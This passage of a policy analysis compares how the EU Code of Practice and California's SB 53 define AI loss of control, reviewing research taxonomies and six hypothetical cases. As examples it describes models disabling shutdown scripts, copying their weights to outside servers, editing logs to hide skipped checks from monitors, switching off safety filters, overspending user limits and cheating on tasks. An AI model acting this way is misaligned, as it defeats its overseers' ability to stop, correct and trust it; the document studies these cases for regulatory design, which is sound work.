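Arnold and Llerena propose a larger change that would require reports on model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. It would also require reports on events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure. The proposal would give state agencies the power to refine these categories by regulation and to investigate serious cases.

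This would have covered the Hugging Face attack without any argument about deception. But METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so a rule that covered every surprising act could overwhelm OES with minor cases. To keep the workload manageable, Arnold and Llerena propose keeping most reports brief, letting companies combine some of them in periodic summaries, and dropping categories once officials understand them. That could work if OES had enough technical staff to write the rules and read the reports.

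A federal law could change incident reporting in California without any amendment to SB 53. SB 53 allows OES to accept compliance with a federal law in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give large developers 15 days to report a covered incident, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. If Congress passed the bill and OES accepted it as a substitute, developers could choose to follow the federal rules.

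KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws also called on AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify. They presented the pact as an addition to government action because they expected the technology to move faster than legislation.

California's legislators have been able to introduce bills in the new session since 7 December, less than a month before OES's first annual incident report is due.

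## Are the definitions precise enough to sort real cases?

Both definitions clearly include a model that escapes, defeats every attempt to stop it and kills hundreds of people, and exclude one that makes a spelling mistake. They are much less useful for the cases in between, which developers are far more likely to encounter.

A definition can be precise in three ways:

- Its words pick out a single concept.
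- It sets a threshold that someone can measure.
- Two assessors who apply it to the same facts reach the same verdict.

A definition may be easy to apply consistently and still miss important cases. Suppose a law defined loss of control as a model continuing to run for 30 minutes after a stop command. Assessors would only need to time the model, and two of them would nearly always agree. But the definition would miss a model that obeys every stop command while secretly sabotaging its own retraining.

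The Code describes a fairly clear concept, the loss of any of three abilities, but gives no threshold. SB 53 gives figures, but an assessor has to apply them to harm that has not happened yet. The assessor must judge whether an evasion could foreseeably kill more than 50 people, with no past catastrophe of this kind to go by.

### Researchers have not settled on one concept

Apollo Research's "Loss of Control Playbook" (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no common definition of "loss of control". Some researchers reserve the term for AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Some write about losing control and others about losing oversight. They also disagree about whether people must be unable to regain control. Definitions from other industries did not help. In car safety, the term can mean that a car leaves its driver's intended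 path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal information.

Two definitions of loss of control show how much the term's meaning varies. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". The Gladstone Action Plan, a policy report, requires a system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. A chatbot that ignores one instruction could meet the first definition but would fall far short of the second. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date".

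*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the fact that most authors never define control itself. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense depends on who holds it and at what level. For example, a hospital manager may lose control over how an AI system schedules nurses but still control whether patients get treated.

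This definition fills a gap in both legal texts, since neither specifies the level at which people must be in control. But it is too broad to copy into a law about models. Under it, a shopkeeper who misses her sales target because a rival's AI undercuts her prices has lost some control over her goals, even if every model involved did exactly what its owner wanted.

### Can people get control back?

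The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. The previous edition required "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether such cases counted.

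*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the phrase "no clear path". It also covers cases where people passively give up control, without any model taking it from them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers the 2026 report's definition for planning emergency responses, because that definition limits the term to catastrophic cases.

Neither legal definition requires control to be hard to regain. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, Appendix 1.2 lists difficulty of reversal as a characteristic that contributes to a systemic risk, but not as an essential one. Requiring it would exclude many trivial failures, but also most of the evidence that developers can collect in time to act on it. OpenAI regained control of the models that broke into Hugging Face, so even that attack would probably fall outside the report's definition.

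### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They plotted those 12 by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from causing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way.

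| Degree | Criteria | Boundary | Scenarios out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can contain easily and cheaply | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult, but possible, to contain | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum, permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

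The advantage over the legal texts is that a regulator could respond differently to each degree. But the lower boundary is less solid than it looks. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that amount for inflation. The same assessment set a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A $500 million event is therefore a deviation under the threshold they chose but would be a bounded loss of control under the lower one.

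Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so the graph cannot show a case where the two differ, as they would if a model hid on thousands of servers for years without doing damage. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that the boundaries are not exact.

Their taxonomy matters for the Code because the Code's definition, read literally, covers events that are already happening. A coding system wiped a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues argue that both are deviations and that the drafters probably did not mean to include them. Their better argument is that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. They also argue that none of the concrete scenarios in the literature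 is this small, but researchers' choice of scenarios doesn't show what the drafters intended.

### How control fails, and how quickly

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from safety engineering. STAMP is a way of modelling accidents, and STPA is its technique for finding hazards. An engineer sets the limits a system must stay within, and a controller, such as a human operator, sends the system commands and receives feedback. If the system goes outside its limits, the controller has lost control.

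The engineer looks for four ways a command can go wrong. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and the operator can order it to lower the pressure. The operator might fail to give the order when it is needed, give it when lowering the pressure is dangerous, give it too late, or keep it in force for too long. The engineer then looks for the cause of each problem. If the operator never gave the order, perhaps a sensor failed, the AI sent back false readings, or the company was too dependent on the plant to slow it down.

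Neither legal definition separates these causes, although the right safeguard depends on the cause. For example, retraining the model will not repair a broken sensor. The method also covers control that weakens over months before anything visibly fails, as staff become complacent or their understanding of the system goes out of date.

Barrett and colleagues worked out their method in detail only for a simple arrangement in which humans control a system containing an AI. They left out self-improving models and interactions between AI agents, both of which matter for loss of control. The method also cannot guarantee that engineers will find every hazard, and someone still has to choose the limits.

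*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses STPA and two related methods to study a coding agent inside an AI company. Under its test, people have control only if they can check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Suppose an agent can delete a company's backups in five minutes, but the monitors raise the alarm after 30. A working off switch would not prevent the deletion. Under the Code, the company could argue that it still has control because it can shut the model down. The paper's time requirement makes that argument much harder, and an auditor can measure both the deletion time and the alarm delay.

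However, according to the same paper, different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly identify different hazards, which is normal for methods that aim to make each judgement open to inspection. Such methods are more useful to a company looking for weaknesses than to a regulator who must treat companies alike.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test on which every assessor would agree. An agent has lost control if it takes an action its operator did not authorise, the action visibly changes something outside the agent, and no safeguard stops the change. Intentions and blocked attempts don't count. The researchers applied this test to 1,800 simulated runs, using a fixed rule to check the record of what had changed. A separate AI model judged runs without seeing the rule's result, and people reviewed the disagreements.

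The rule worked because the researchers had specified in advance what each agent was allowed to do. Few companies have a complete list of permitted actions for an agent that writes code all day. The rule also has no minimum level of harm, so deleting one email without permission counts as a loss of control.

### Six test cases

All six cases below involve the same hypothetical model. It is on the EU market, both texts cover it, and it is good enough at hacking to shut down several hospital networks at once.

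| Case | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged test.** The model disables a shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs, but testers can still cut the power. | Evidence of the risk, but no loss of control yet. Open: what failure rate still counts as "reliably" | Probably evidence of a catastrophic risk. Open: whether the risk is "material" |
| **Copied weights.** The model copies its weights to a rented server. The copy runs for a day, harming nobody, until engineers delete it. | Yes, people lost control of the copy | Yes, the model evaded control and could foreseeably have caused a catastrophe |
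| **Deleted data.** Told to clear old test records, the model deletes a company's customer data. It stops when told to. | Probably no. Open: how far "reliably direct" extends | No |
| **Edited logs.** During internal use, the model changes its logs to hide from monitors that it skipped security checks. | Evidence of the risk. Open: whether staff have already lost control | Probably evidence of a catastrophic risk. Open: whether escaping monitoring counts as evading control |
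| **Overspending.** In 300,000 deployments, the model ignores its users' spending limits and wastes $4,000 each time. | Probably yes | Probably no. Open: whether a common cause makes this a single incident |
| **Disabled filter.** At a user's request, the model switches off the developer's filter against hacking. The user then directs it in an attack. | Probably no; the signatory would assess this as cyber offence | Open: whether the model or the user evaded the developer's control |

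Both texts define a risk, so an event matters mainly as evidence of what could happen next. In the staged test, the testers keep control because they can cut the power. But a customer who runs the model in a distant data centre may have only the shutdown script, and the test shows that the script can fail.

The copied weights are the clearest case under both texts, although whether SB 53 covers them depends on the model's hacking ability. The Code's wording would also cover a weaker model, but the AI Office and the signatory might then disagree about whether the risk was systemic.

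Classifying the data deletion requires distinguishing a mistake from a loss of control. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists "lack of performance reliability" separately from misalignment with human intent, which supports treating a misread order as an ordinary mistake. The AI Office could reply that the Code's definition of loss of control contains the word "reliably". The signatory has the better argument, because it could correct the model as soon as it noticed the problem. The answer is clearer under SB 53. The model did not evade anyone's control, since it followed the order as it understood it and stopped when told to.

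In the case of the edited logs, staff can still shut the model down and retrain it, but they can't tell whether it follows their instructions, so they arguably can no longer "reliably direct" it. SB 53 weakly suggests that monitoring is separate from control, because its definition of a critical safety incident, in AGORA's copy, refers to subverting the developer's "controls or monitoring". Even if the two are separate, a model that hides its behaviour and can attack hospitals is evidence that a catastrophic evasion is foreseeable.

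The overspending totals $1.2 billion, which is above SB 53's damage threshold, but the law's single-incident condition probably excludes it. The Code has no such condition, and the AI Act's idea of harm that spreads at scale fits the case well. The signatory could again blame poor reliability, but that is less convincing when the model exceeds a clear limit hundreds of thousands of times. By cost alone, Stix and colleagues would class the case as a deviation, since $1.2 billion is below their threshold.

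The disabled filter is harder to classify than ordinary misuse, in which the user evades the developer's control. Here the model switched off the control itself, but did so for the user. SB 53's wording does not exclude a model that evades its developer to obey its user. Under the Code, the case looks less like loss of control because a human was directing the model throughout.

The researchers' definitions divide the cases differently. None of the six would meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition, unless correcting the overspending model proved extremely costly. *The Missing Boundary*'s test would include the copied weights, the deleted data, the edited logs and the overspending, because in each case the model made a change that nobody had authorised. An assessor would have to decide whether the user or the developer gives authorisation before classifying the disabled filter.

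### The case for open wording

Supporters of open wording can point to how fast AI changes. Recital (i) of the Code calls for a purposive reading to keep the chapter "effective, relevant, and future-proof". This helps in the overspending case, because the Code can cover agents that overspend in 300,000 places at once without its drafters having had to foresee them. SB 53's single-incident condition is more exact, but it probably excludes the $1.2 billion of harm in this case.

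Open wording is also harder to game. If a developer trained a model only to pass a fixed shutdown test, the Code would still let the AI Office ask whether people can reliably shut the model down in real use.

But a company can also exploit open wording by choosing a convenient interpretation. The developer whose model edited its logs could call the episode a reliability problem and give it one line in its assessment. A rule that covered any hidden change to a monitoring log would make this harder. The case of the deleted data shows that the wording could also be read too broadly. If "reliably direct" covers every misread order, serious cases will be harder to find among the many minor ones.

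### The case for tight wording

Fair notice is the principle that people should be able to tell what the law requires before they are punished for breaking it. A careful lawyer could not tell a developer with confidence whether SB 53's evasion clause applies to the disabled filter or the edited logs. This is a serious objection to the clause when a fine depends on the answer.

It is weaker when a signatory only has to decide what to include in an assessment. A signatory that isn't sure about the deleted data can describe the episode briefly and explain why the risk is low. Under recital (c) of the Code, the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, so including a doubtful case need not take much work.

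Precise wording also makes reports comparable. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature calls for "standardized, and objective reporting", but developers set their own thresholds. Two companies could each record 12 failures in 100 shutdown tests, and one could report a crossed threshold while the other reported nothing unusual. If both had to publish the number of failures on the same test, readers could compare the models without agreeing on what "reliable" means.

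Precise rules are also easier to enforce. A rule against model weights leaving approved servers would let an official settle the copied-weights case from network records, without proving what the copy might have done. But a precise rule can still sort cases badly if the concept behind it is flawed, as SB 53's single-incident condition shows.

Broad wording therefore seems better for deciding which risks a developer must study, and precise wording for deciding which events it must record and explain. A regulator could use both by keeping a broad definition and adding a short list of observable events, such as a failed shutdown command, weights leaving approved storage, or a model altering a log or a safety filter. The developer would have to explain any event on the list, even though the event would not prove that anyone had lost control. The list would cover four of the six cases, but not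 the deleted data or the overspending, where someone would still have to judge how serious and widespread the failure was.

The EU could do this without rewriting the Code, because recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance. In California, a binding list would probably need an amendment to SB 53. Either regulator could test a draft first by giving the same case files to several assessors and counting how often they disagree.
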